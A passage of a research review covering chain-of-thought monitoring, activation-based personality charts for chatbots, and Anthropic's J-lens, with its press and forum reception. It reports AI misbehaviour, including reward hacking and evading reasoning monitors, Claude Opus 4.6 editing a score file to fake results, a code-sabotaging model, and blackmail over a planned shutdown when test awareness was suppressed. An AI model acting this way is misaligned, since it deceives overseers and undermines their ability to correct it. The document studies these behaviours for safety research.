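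One philosophical objection comes from *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), which argues that imitating the step-by-step way people think through a problem is itself a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. That may be correct, but a process can count as reasoning even when the text gives a poor account of it, as happens when people explain their own decisions.

An imperfect reasoning trace can still contain evidence that is hard to get elsewhere. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when training rewards only the final output, the model has little direct pressure to keep things out of its reasoning, so the reasoning may include what the model is rewarded for hiding in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* tested this by having one language model check another's reasoning for reward hacking during coding tasks.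 Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

A model may also be able to hide less on hard tasks if it needs to write out its reasoning to solve them. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi's review of Google's report, says the released model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

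Kambhampati and colleagues still think it unwise to depend on traces for safety until someone shows that they correspond to internal computations. But a monitor can be useful if the text mentions problems more often when there are problems, even if it doesn't fully describe the computation. The hint experiments suggest that this is frequently the case. The Google run shows that training can weaken that connection, so a monitor that works on one model may fail on the next.

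The two sides partly have different readers in mind. A monitor searches for signs that something is wrong, while most users read a trace to decide whether the answer is right. If the runner read in the trace that the model was recommending a physiotherapist to avoid blame, she would have good reason to get a second opinion. She would learn much less from a trace that was only about her knee, because a model that was avoiding blame could have written the same thing.

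## Personality charts drawn from a chatbot's activations

Software calculates each trait in a personality chart from the model's activations, not from the model's own account of what it is doing. The chart could in principle show sycophancy that the reasoning trace leaves out, but someone first has to define sycophancy with examples. Two experiments at the MIT Media Lab have tried such charts with ordinary users. In both, the researchers treated the calculated scores as the truth about the chatbot, so much of what they found depends on whether the scores are accurate.

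### From opposite prompts to a score

For the first study, Karny and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each trait, another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of system prompts that called for opposite behaviour. One empathy prompt instructed the model to show compassion and genuine care, while its opposite instructed it to give only facts and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. Claude also wrote forty situations, such as a close friend losing a job. Llama responded to each situation under all ten prompts, producing 400 replies per trait.

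GPT-4.1-mini then rated how strongly each reply expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept replies to the empathetic prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to the unempathetic prompts only if they scored below 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each reply and over all the replies of each kind, then subtracted one average from the other:

trait vector v = average activation for the trait − average activation for its opposite

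Both kinds of reply deal with the same situations, so whatever they share, such as talk of lost jobs, should largely cancel out. The resulting feature direction should capture the difference between a warm reply and a cold one.

To score a new chatbot, the software runs its system prompt through the model, takes the activation a at the last token, and works out how far a extends along v:

score = a·v / ‖v‖²

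The top of the fraction, a·v, multiplies the matching numbers in a and v and adds the results. The bottom, ‖v‖², is the squared length of v. If a = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0), then a·v = 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and ‖v‖² = 2² + 0² = 4, so the score is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. This means the activation extends 1.5 times as far in the trait vector's direction as the trait vector itself does.

Dividing by the squared length gives every trait the same unit, so the average reply with a trait always scores exactly 1 more than the average reply without it. But a score of zero doesn't necessarily mark the midpoint between the two averages. For example, if the empathetic replies averaged (4, 1) and the unempathetic ones (2, 1), v would again be (2, 0). The empathetic average would score 2, the unempathetic average 1, and their midpoint, (3, 1), would score 1.5. Because the chart labels every positive score "empathetic",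 it would give that label to the average unempathetic reply too.

Zero is the true midpoint only if the two averages have the same length. The researchers later rescale the scores, but this stretches the positive and negative sides without moving zero. Real activations may be much less lopsided than my example, but a misplaced zero would help explain an odd result in the second study.

Shorter system prompts produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were reliable only when the prompt was written in complete, properly punctuated sentences. A user could therefore change the chart by padding a prompt, without changing the chatbot's behavior.

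### The sunburst, the drift panel and the alerts

Karny and colleagues display the scores as a sunburst, a round chart with two rings. The inner ring holds the green, red and grey sectors, and the outer ring has a wedge for each trait that sticks out further as its score rises. Hovering over a wedge shows a short description, a percentage and the name of the opposite trait. They chose a circle because people pay more attention to the top items in a list, and because the jagged outline gives an impression of the whole personality before anyone reads a number.

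A chart drawn only from the system prompt can go out of date, because a chatbot's character can change as people talk to it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) followed three open models along a direction in their activations that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. The models drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and stayed stable in conversations about coding. Charts may therefore go out of date fastest for people who use a chatbot for emotional support.

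Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, describe a version that recalculates the scores after every user message, using the whole conversation so far. Below the sunburst they added a drift panel, inspired partly by an online demonstration of the Assistant Axis. The user picks a trait and sees a row of dots, one for each turn, placed between the trait and its opposite. Clicking an earlier dot restores that turn's sunburst and scrolls the chat to the corresponding message.

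The software also sends alerts, so that people don't have to watch the panel. After each turn, it finds the trait whose score has changed most since the previous turn and posts a "Behavioral Swing" message in the chat with the trait's name. The message, the dot and the wedge all pulse.

As described, this rule always picks out the trait that changed most after each turn, even if the change was tiny. It also tends to pick traits whose scores change easily. In simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant, messages written to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages written to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

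Suppose the runner spends ten turns arguing that she should race on Sunday. The sycophancy score rises by 0.05 each turn, while the score for sounding robotic goes up or down by 0.1. Every alert would be about sounding robotic, even though the chatbot had moved halfway to the "sycophantic" end of the scale. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only the latest two turns is a limitation and suggest describing changes over the whole conversation.

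### Eighty people, with and without a chart

In the first study, 80 people in the United States each wrote a system prompt for a companion chatbot that would support them through difficult times. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and could revise the prompt. Forty-two saw the sunburst, and the rest saw only a list of the traits with definitions.

Participants' predictions were wrong on eleven of the fifteen traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse, and were generally too flattering. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. In MIT's interview *3 Questions* (2026), Pat Pataranutaporn, who led the research, calls this a blind spot and argues that people need tools to understand a chatbot before they start using it.

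I think the finding is weaker than it sounds. Participants' predictions correlated positively with the scores on all fifteen traits (0.68 for empathy), so people could evidently tell which prompts would score higher. Their errors were in how high the scores would be, which depends on how ratings are matched to scores. A rating of 9 out of 10 for empathy counted as a prediction of 0.8, which a chatbot could reach only with a prompt nearly as extreme as those written to push the trait to its limit. Few people who choose 9 out of 10 on a questionnaire mean anything that extreme. Karny and colleagues accept that converting the ratings may have made predictions look too extreme.

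The eleven traits also overlap, because the chart splits each of eight trait vectors into two labels. Participants overestimated "funny" and underestimated "serious", which is largely the same mistake counted twice. The same goes for "casual" and "formal", and for "honest" and "sycophantic".

Some of the scores also tracked their traits poorly. To check them, the researchers had Claude write system prompts that expressed each trait at five levels of intensity, then calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the intended level explains (1 is a perfect match). R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five traits, but only about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. When a participant expected a factual chatbot and the score indicated otherwise, the participant may well have been right. But poor scores can't fully explain the participants' misjudgments, because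 the largest was of seriousness, a trait whose scores matched the intended levels well.

### Popular, but it didn't change the chatbots

People who saw the sunburst chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But the chatbots they designed did not differ significantly in final trait scores from those designed by people who never saw it. The number of prompts people tried did not differ significantly either, averaging 1.64 with the chart and 1.58 without. Both groups were already very satisfied with the character they had created, so perhaps few people saw any reason to change it.

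One participant's experience suggests how the chart could be useful. This person had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the chart gave them little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. This is a single anecdote involving two of the less reliable trait vectors, but it is the kind of warning a designer would hope for. Karny and colleagues suggest that people might act on such warnings more often if they had a harder task, more practice, or prompts that made them reason first.

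The result for trust is less convincing. After the conversation, Karny and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the model, given that models can be sycophantic or honest. Trust averaged 5.60 out of 7 with the chart and 5.13 without it (p = .042, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the chart had no effect). But the group that saw the chart had also been slightly, though not significantly, more trusting beforehand, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The researchers made ten comparisons of questionnaire answers between the groups, and only the difference in trust after the conversation was significant.

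The chart may have raised trust a little, but I wouldn't be surprised if a repeat of the experiment found nothing. Karny and colleagues report the same main results in the version published at a 2026 conference, and still present the rise in trust as an effect of the chart. Pataranutaporn told MIT that higher trust with unchanged designs shows that transparency alone is not enough. If the extra trust is real, it is a reason for caution, because the chatbots people trusted more were no different.

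### A chart that keeps up with the conversation

The second study had 246 participants and used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its chart covered six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, sophistication, and how romantic and how robotic the chatbot was. An early version of the paper describes a slightly different score, cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the activation and would give 0.95 instead of 1.5 in the worked example.

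Everyone took part in two sessions, one with a formal, obedient assistant and one with a bold role-playing character that didn't always have to obey. In each session, participants read the system prompt, predicted the six traits on scales from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. In the second, 81 people had no chart, 85 had a fixed sunburst drawn from the system prompt, and 80 had the updating sunburst with the drift panel and alerts.

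Karny and colleagues measured calibration by how far people's ratings were from the scores. They converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to +1, and then calculated the root mean squared error for each person:

error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

One participant, P224, rated the chatbot's empathy at +1, the highest possible value, when the empathy score had averaged −0.38 over the conversation. The difference is 1.38, and its square is about 1.90. If P224 had matched the other five scores exactly, the average of the six squares would be 1.90 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.32, and the error, which is the square root of that average, would be about 0.56. Squaring gives large disagreements extra weight, so a single trait can account for most of a person's error. In the first session, when nobody had a chart, errors averaged between about 0.6 and 0.7.

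In the second session, people with either kind of chart made smaller errors than people without one. The table gives Cohen's d, where a negative number means a smaller error.

| Rating | Score used for comparison | Either chart against none | Updating chart against fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | From the system prompt | −0.49 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | From the system prompt | −0.34 | No significant difference |
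| After the chat | At the last turn | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Average over all turns | −0.36 | −0.32 |

The last row is the fairest test, because participants were rating how the chatbot had behaved over the whole conversation. The effects are modest: assuming bell curves as before, a random person with a chart would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60 per cent of the time. The charts helped mainly the people who talked to the role-playing character. That character's scores also moved slightly more in simulated conversations.

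People with the updating chart said they looked at it more often and used it more in their ratings. They found it more innovative than the fixed chart but less clear. They rated the drift panel's helpfulness 4.96 out of 7, which is above the midpoint, but people in the first study were much more enthusiastic about the sunburst.

Over this study, trust rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale among people who never saw a chart, and their belief that they could predict the model's behaviour rose by 0.41. Neither rose significantly among people who saw a chart. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that the charts reduced overconfidence. They may be right, since people without a chart became more confident without becoming more accurate by this measure. But a significant rise in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The result also fits poorly with the first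 study, in which people with the chart ended up more trusting than people without it.

### Who is wrong when the reader and the score disagree?

After talking to the chatbot for ten minutes, P224 gave it the highest empathy rating on the scale. The score put it on the unempathetic side. The study counts the whole gap of 1.38 as P224's mistake, but an error in the score would produce the same gap. TalkTuner's guesses could be checked against users' real ages and genders, but there is no recorded level of empathy for a chatbot. How its replies come across to the reader is surely a large part of what empathy means here.

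Karny and colleagues offer evidence for the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 system prompts for each trait, ten at each of ten levels of intensity, and the researchers calculated scores for each prompt combined with twenty different questions. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, far better than in the first study. The first attempts at toxicity and sycophancy had performed poorly, so the researchers collected five times as many replies for those traits and switched to a stronger model to judge them. Three people also checked how strongly the prompts expressed each trait.

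This is good evidence that the scores track what a system prompt asks for, but not that they track how the chatbot then behaves, because the human raters read only the prompts and not the replies. A model can clearly represent an instruction to be extremely empathetic in its activations and still write something clumsy. The scores probably track behavior even less well after ten minutes of conversation, when the activations also reflect everything the user has written.

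Other research gives reason to doubt that a score measures what a reader judges. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which finds a sycophancy direction in much the same way, warns that a difference between averages can separate two sets of activations without showing that the model uses that direction to make decisions. The paper therefore also tests whether pushing the model along the direction makes its answers more or less sycophantic. Karny and colleagues describe their vectors as causing the traits, but their validation measured only how well scores matched prompts.

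The topic of conversation can also affect a personality score. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gave a model 948 situations under four different system prompts, three of which called for different kinds of sycophancy. For the same situation, the activations under two different prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Sycophancy changed the activations only slightly, so the researchers had to subtract a baseline activation for the same situation before they could study it. The personality chart's formula has no such step. If the runner switched from discussing her knee to her father's illness, the empathy score might rise because that topic often goes with sympathetic replies, even if the chatbot stayed just as brisk.

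A single wedge may also cover several different traits. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) builds a separate direction for each of several ways of showing empathy. Perhaps P224 appreciated a chatbot that asked good questions, while the score mostly reflected consoling words. Similarly, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes going along with a user's factual claims from going along with their opinions, and reports that treating the two separately makes sycophancy easier to reduce. The runner would want to know which kind a rising sycophancy score reflected, because agreeing that her knee is fine is much more dangerous than flattering her taste in running shoes.

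### Two odd results from the first session

Talking to the chatbot made people less accurate by the study's measure. Compared with the scores from the system prompt, the average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Errors were also larger after the chat than before it when the researchers compared the later ratings with the average or final scores instead. Karny and colleagues conclude that interacting with a model doesn't help people form an accurate picture of its behaviour. They may be right, since a charming chatbot might well mislead people, but ten minutes of reading someone's replies normally teaches us something about them. If the scores don't match the replies very well, the ratings of people who paid attention to the replies would move away from the scores and be counted as less accurate.

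Participants' ratings after the chat also matched the direction of the final score, above or below zero, only about 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance. It is hard to believe that people judge chatbots this poorly, because one of the six traits is toxic versus respectful, and most people can tell whether a chatbot is insulting them. The figure is an average, so participants may have done well on some traits and badly on others. But it is also roughly what one would expect if zero on the chart isn't the neutral point. A chatbot that participants correctly found fairly warm could then have a negative empathy score, and their ratings would be counted as wrong.

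The charts brought people's ratings closer to the scores but did not make people any better at saying which way the chatbot leaned (p = .67). One explanation is that people who see a chart learn to give less extreme ratings. Suppose P224 had seen that most wedges were fairly short and had therefore rated empathy at +0.3 instead of +1. The difference from the score would have fallen from 1.38 to 0.68, and the overall error from 0.56 to 0.28. By the study's measure, P224's calibration would have been twice as good, even though P224 would still have thought the chatbot empathetic when its score was on the unempathetic side.

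This probably doesn't explain everything. The updating chart did better than the fixed one on the average over the conversation, which suggests that some people followed the changes. But people with the updating chart would also have seen many more readings, and so had more chances to learn what a typical score looks like.

### Following the chart without copying it

In the second session, the sunburst chart was on the screen beside the form while people made their predictions, so it more or less showed them the answers the researchers were looking for. The charts also had their largest effect in this session.

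Karny and colleagues reply that participants did not merely copy the chart, and the results support them. Anyone who had copied it would have got the direction of nearly every trait right. Copying should also have helped people with the updating chart give final ratings that matched the last turn's scores, since only their chart showed those scores, but they had no significant advantage.

However, a chart can influence people who don't copy it. A participant who was going to rate the chatbot's empathy at +10 might see a short wedge and choose +6 instead, which would be scored as an improvement whether or not the wedge was right. Even if the software had drawn the wedges at random, following the chart would have reduced people's measured errors, as long as the researchers used the same random numbers as the correct answers. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could misuse this influence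 by displaying less sycophancy than its software had measured, making people more inclined to believe the chatbot.

The way to resolve this is to compare both the scores and the participants' ratings with the judgments of people who have read the conversations but not seen a chart. If those readers agreed with the scores, P224 was probably charmed by a cold chatbot, and the chart would have been a useful correction. If they agreed with P224, the charts in this study made people's judgment worse. The researchers logged the scores for every user message in every group, whether or not a chart was shown, so much of the data for this comparison should already exist.

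### The "human-like" wedge

Neither study measured unease or mind attribution. Participants answered questions about trust, how well they could predict the model, and how useful and clear the chart was. A participant could have found the sunburst creepy and still rated it helpful.

The second chart would have been well suited to asking whether people see a mind in the chatbot. One of its scales runs from "robotic" to "human-like", and in simulated conversations a single message designed to make the assistant more human-like moved this score by 0.45. A participant with the updating chart could chat for a few minutes, watch the "human-like" wedge grow and then see an alert about a behavioural swing. The growth means only that the activations have moved towards those that go with less robotic replies, but a lonely person might take it as a sign that the chatbot was becoming conscious.

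Pataranutaporn called the chart "something like a brain scan for AI" and immediately added that AI doesn't have a human brain, but the comparison could still encourage that reading. Percentages and wedges might instead make the chatbot seem more mechanical, as Viégas and Wattenberg hoped plain dials would. The updating chart could also be more unsettling than the fixed one, because a personality that changes while you watch is harder to think of as a setting. These are all inferences from other research, and a few extra questions at the end of either experiment would have provided better evidence.

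## The J-lens: public reactions to Claude's unspoken concepts

A few hundred people have used TalkTuner or the personality charts in experiments. Many more have read about the J-lens, Anthropic's method for listing words that a model is representing but hasn't written. Anthropic announced it on 6 July 2026, and news outlets in the United States, South Korea and India covered it, sometimes describing it as a discovery of private thoughts or even consciousness. The company's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised a book-length paper and linked to free code, commentaries by invited experts and a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia, where anyone could try the method on open models.

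Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who read about the J-lens or tried it. The reactions come from journalists, scientists and forum users who chose to comment, so they show the kinds of response it drew but not how common each was.

### From an activation to a list of words

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. The J-lens first allows for what the remaining layers usually do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured this with a Jacobian, a table that records how much each number in the model's final activation changes when a number in an earlier activation changes slightly. They calculated Jacobians on a thousand pieces of text and averaged them into one table, J, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the J-lens works like this:

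scores at layer ℓ = unembedding matrix × J × activation at layer ℓ

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix used the first as the score for "web" and the second as the score for "spider". For a middle-layer activation of (3, 1), the logit lens would rank "web" first. If the later layers usually double the first number and then swap the two, the J-lens would turn (3, 1) into (1, 6) and rank "spider" first.

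The average covers the model's later words as well as its next one, so a word can rank high long before the model would output it. Averaging over many texts also removes most of the effects specific to any one text. A high-ranking word is therefore one that this activation tends to make the model more likely to output, not part of a sentence that the model has already composed but not shown.

In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they just show the next word. The interesting results come from the layers in between. When Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the list contained "ERROR". When it read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the list contained the protein's biological function.

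Anthropic calls the patterns behind these words the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues define it as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a small number of word directions, usually no more than 25. *J-Space* (2026), a technical article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warns that the J-space is not a separate part of the network, despite its name. The same activations carry everything else the model is doing, and the J-space part never accounted for more than a tenth of their variation.

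### Eight legs or six

In the best-known example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the model's middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer.

The word could have been a by-product that played no part in the answer. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues took the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the amounts of each in the activation, leaving the rest alone. If an activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edit would be:

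new activation = old activation − 4 × "spider" direction + 4 × "ant" direction

After the swap, Claude answered "6".

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concepts, "spider" and "ant", typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, "8" and "6", and before the model had worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the animal swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction might already contain a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". If that were how it worked, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

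The swap clearly worked in the spider example, but the method often fails. On 50 similar two-step questions, it produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's announcement also describes replacing "France" with "China", which changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. When the researchers tried similar swaps on countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 attempts worked, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

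Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated parts of the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He describes the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of commentaries that Anthropic invited. He considers the core claims replicated, but not every experiment worked. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, perhaps because his questions were too easy. His group also could not reproduce the results for poetry and arithmetic.

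### A workspace and two meanings of "conscious"

Anthropic's larger claim is that these words work like the contents of a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems that work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to those systems so that we can talk about it and reason with it.

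Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could report the words in its J-space, hold a word there on request while copying an unrelated sentence, and use the same word in several tasks. Much of its routine processing did not depend on these words. When the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

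Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for report, reasoning and control, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it feels like to be in a state. Anthropic argued that its results bear on access consciousness and wrote that they don't show Claude has experiences or feelings.

The same announcement, however, describes the words as being on Claude's "mind" and Claude as "privately noticing" that it is being tested. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude not to think about something, but the concept often appeared in the J-space anyway, frequently alongside "damn" and "failure". Anthropic wrote that it was as though Claude were recognising its own lapse. Readers could still imagine a person talking to themselves, even if they accepted every disclaimer about feelings.

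### What journalists made of it

Some of the coverage was careful. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* said near the top that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything, and noted that the paper used the word "conscious" more than 200 times. The Washington Examiner ran a very matter-of-fact headline, *AI-model Claude has ‘internal neural patterns’*.

Other writers made stronger claims than Anthropic had. Lee (2026) covered the announcement for South Korea's Financial News in *AI Has an Inner Mind Too*, and the journalist Mathew Ingram discussed it in a newsletter. A month later, *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026), an article for IBM, described the reactions as polarised.

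| What Anthropic reported | What others wrote or understood |
|---|---|
| The structure emerged during training without anyone designing it | Claude apparently came up with the idea on its own (Ingram) |
| Claude represents words that it doesn't write | It has a "secret area for thinking" (a phrase Ingram relays from others) |
| The words have functions associated with conscious access | A study "confirmed" a hidden consciousness (Lee's headline) |
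| The experiments don't show that Claude has experiences | Anthropic claims its models are conscious like us (a frequent reading, according to Bergmann) |

The small change in the first row matters because "came up with the idea" presents a result of training as Claude's decision, as does "carved out" in the Axios headline. Training adjusts a model's numbers until it predicts and responds better, and in this case the adjustments produced a shared format for intermediate results. Readers who think Claude decided to build the place may naturally ask what it wanted to hide there.

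Anthropic's announcement contributed to the suggestion of secrecy by repeatedly contrasting what Claude thinks with what it says. A busy reporter would have found that suggestion hard to remove. Ingram did offer "computationally storing" as an alternative to "thinking", though as an aside.

The paper also reached people well outside AI research. Forrest and Caravello discussed it on a law firm's podcast, in *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*. Mint opened an article with an experiment in which researchers told Claude to count to five and "introspect deeply". None of this coverage measured unease. Axios reported that Anthropic found some of the results "concerning", but the concern was that models might misbehave, not that the results felt eerie.

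### Interest from scientists, doubts from engineers

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, gave the most enthusiastic response. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They hold that being conscious of something is simply having it enter the workspace, and that nothing further needs explaining. They judge that the J-space meets their first criterion for machine consciousness, global availability, and shows early signs of the second, self-monitoring.

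If Dehaene and Naccache are right about consciousness, the headlines about a conscious Claude are less wrong than they look, though "confirmed" would still be too strong. They list large differences between Claude and a person. Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and no activity of its own between inputs. They also think it has not yet been fully demonstrated that information enters the model's workspace all at once, as it does in human brains.

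They also proposed tests, and Anthropic ran some before they had finished writing. One resembles a conditioning task in which a person must remember a signal across a delay. Claude saw sequences in which the first word determined the last, with distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. This is probably the most useful result of the workspace comparison so far, because the comparison made a prediction that could easily have failed.

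Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, were more cautious. In their commentary, they accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single connected stream, and less sure still that the stream has the structure the theory describes in the brain. Unrelated representations could all appear in the J-lens simply because each makes some word more likely. They think the results should modestly raise the probability that language models have experiences, but they remain very uncertain.

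Nanda found the philosophical claim the least interesting part of the paper and declined to judge it. He was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, as engineers had already suspected. He expects the J-lens to help investigators think of explanations they would otherwise miss, but also to produce many false positives.

Technical readers who discussed the paper on an AI safety forum included admirers and sceptics. One complained that the announcement never mentions the logit lens, although the paper acknowledges that this older, simpler method captures much of the same structure. The same reader pointed out that a method for finding words a model might produce will naturally find something like a buffer of words it might produce soon. Others asked whether the J-space consists almost entirely of words only because the method can't detect anything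 else. *J-Space* announced that "No soul was detected!" but praised the tool.

Some forum users enjoyed themselves. One told Qwen to copy a sentence and think about ocean creatures only when it reached "wooden", but words such as "whale" and "lobster" appeared several words too early. Another commenter tried a version of the exercise in their own head and also thought of the sea creature too early. Epley's theory of anthropomorphism predicts this kind of comparison, since people reason about unfamiliar things by analogy with themselves. Neither user showed any sign of discomfort.

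### Reading denial in a list

A more worrying example from the same forum shows how quickly people can turn a list of words into a story about a model. Someone used the public demonstration to ask a Qwen model about its alignment, meaning whether its goals match what its developers intend. One commenter took the decoded words as evidence that the right question can make Qwen think of itself as a misaligned liar, and found this slightly concerning.

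Another commenter read the model's word lists in order from layer 18 to layer 63. The early lists had many words of incredulity, such as "What" and "incredibly". Words of denial came next, followed by "absolutely", "honestly", "genuinely" and "unequivocally". "Yes" appeared only around layers 45 to 52, while most layers contained some form of denial.

The lists in that sequence contain no verbs joining the words, and they don't show who is honest or what is being denied. Readers add those connections themselves, and it is hard not to make up a story in which the model is shocked by the accusation and prepares to deny it, admits the truth for a moment, and then covers the admission with claims of honesty.

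The same words also have a more ordinary explanation. When a model is about to write a firm denial, its activations should make the vocabulary of firm denial more likely, and the J-lens measures this effect. One commenter noted that "absolutely" may be the start of "absolutely not". "Yes" is an obvious candidate answer to any yes-or-no question, so its brief appearance isn't necessarily a confession.

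The display makes the exciting account easier to find. Neuronpedia shows up to eight words per layer at each position in the text, so with 46 layers a reader can choose from as many as 368 entries at a single position. Reading down the layers also feels like following a train of thought, although the model passes through all of them before it produces one token. When a user selects a word, the panel shows the computation that leads to the next word, so someone who clicks on "No" to see why the model said it sees the computation for the word after it instead.

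The runner with the sore knee faced the same temptation on a smaller scale. She saw the words "injury", "doctor" and "liability" and inferred a worry about blame that the words alone didn't establish.

In a test before release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. "Realistic" appeared in the J-space as Claude decided to make the edit, and Anthropic suggested that this probably reflected an intention to make the fake data look plausible. A forum reader thought the words that appeared in the J-space early in this example looked more like guesses at the next word, and one of them, "improved", was the next word. "Manipulation", which appeared as Claude typed the false values, is harder to explain that way.

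### Comparison prompts and interventions

The easiest way to test such an interpretation is to change the question. Someone who suspects Qwen of hiding something could ask it whether a fictional accountant is a liar, or whether Paris is in Germany. If "honestly" and "absolutely" appear whenever the model is about to answer with a firm no, they aren't evidence of how it represents itself. The experiment in which Claude counted to five needs a similar check. The J-lens showed "thoughts" and "consciousness" while Claude counted, but the researchers had told it to introspect, so related words would appear even if it weren't introspecting. They could compare this result with what the J-lens shows when Claude is told to count while "thinking deeply" about gardening.

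Anthropic made some good comparisons of this kind. When one of its models that had learned to write sabotaged code began replying to an ordinary coding request, its J-space contained "fake", "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately", while an unmodified model's contained nothing similar. In another experiment, Claude described what it was like to be itself while the researchers suppressed its J-space, and its language became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described another person's experience in an imagined scene, so the J-space seems to support writing about experience in general. Without that comparison, the first result could easily have become a headline about switching off Claude's inner life.

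When a forum user tried a similar question on a different model, Gemma 3 12B, the words about lying did not appear in a comparable way, though "pretending" and some obscenities did. Wording also matters. In one example from the public demonstration, Qwen successfully avoids thinking about ocean creatures, whereas the paper reports that models often fail at such instructions. The demonstration's builder had noticed the discrepancy and kept the example after one of the paper's authors replied that results vary a lot with the prompt.

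Comparison prompts can show that a word is associated with a particular situation, but not that it affects the answer. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about as often when Claude was continuing the text as when it was naming the language, yet swapping the word changed Claude's output only in the second task. A word can therefore be in the J-space without affecting what the model is doing. To test the story about Qwen, a researcher would have to weaken the words about lying and see whether Qwen's answer changed.

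Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 act as an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and his plan to shut the assistant down. Claude never resorted to blackmail, and its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers suppressed such words, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concluded that Claude's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

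Nanda's "boring hypothesis" is that suppressing the direction for "fake" also makes Claude less likely to write the word, and that a model may behave differently if it hasn't written that the scenario looks fake. He still expects some real effect, because Claude had avoided blackmail even when it did not mention a test.

He was more impressed by an experiment that ruled out this explanation. Claude saw a series of choices between A and B, was told that its last choice had made it "happy" or "sad", and had to answer with a single letter. Swapping Claude's internal directions for repeating and switching made it switch when it would have repeated its last choice, and vice versa. Because Claude wrote only one letter, it couldn't have talked itself into the new answer.

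Anyone using the J-lens as an alarm also needs to know how often it gives false alarms. One forum user compared it to reading the mind of a law-abiding police officer, who thinks about crime all day. Another tested the J-lens on a small Qwen model that sometimes relied on a misleading hint without saying so. The J-lens was a good source of hypotheses about what the model was doing, but it detected these cases no better than a program that counted words in the transcript.

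### Software that writes the sentence

The J-lens shows people words, which they have to turn into a sentence themselves. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had introduced a method that uses three copies of the same language model to convert an activation into ordinary prose.

The first copy is the model under study, and the researchers leave it unchanged. They take an activation from it and give it to the second copy, the verbalizer, which writes a description. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation:

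original activation → written description → reconstructed activation

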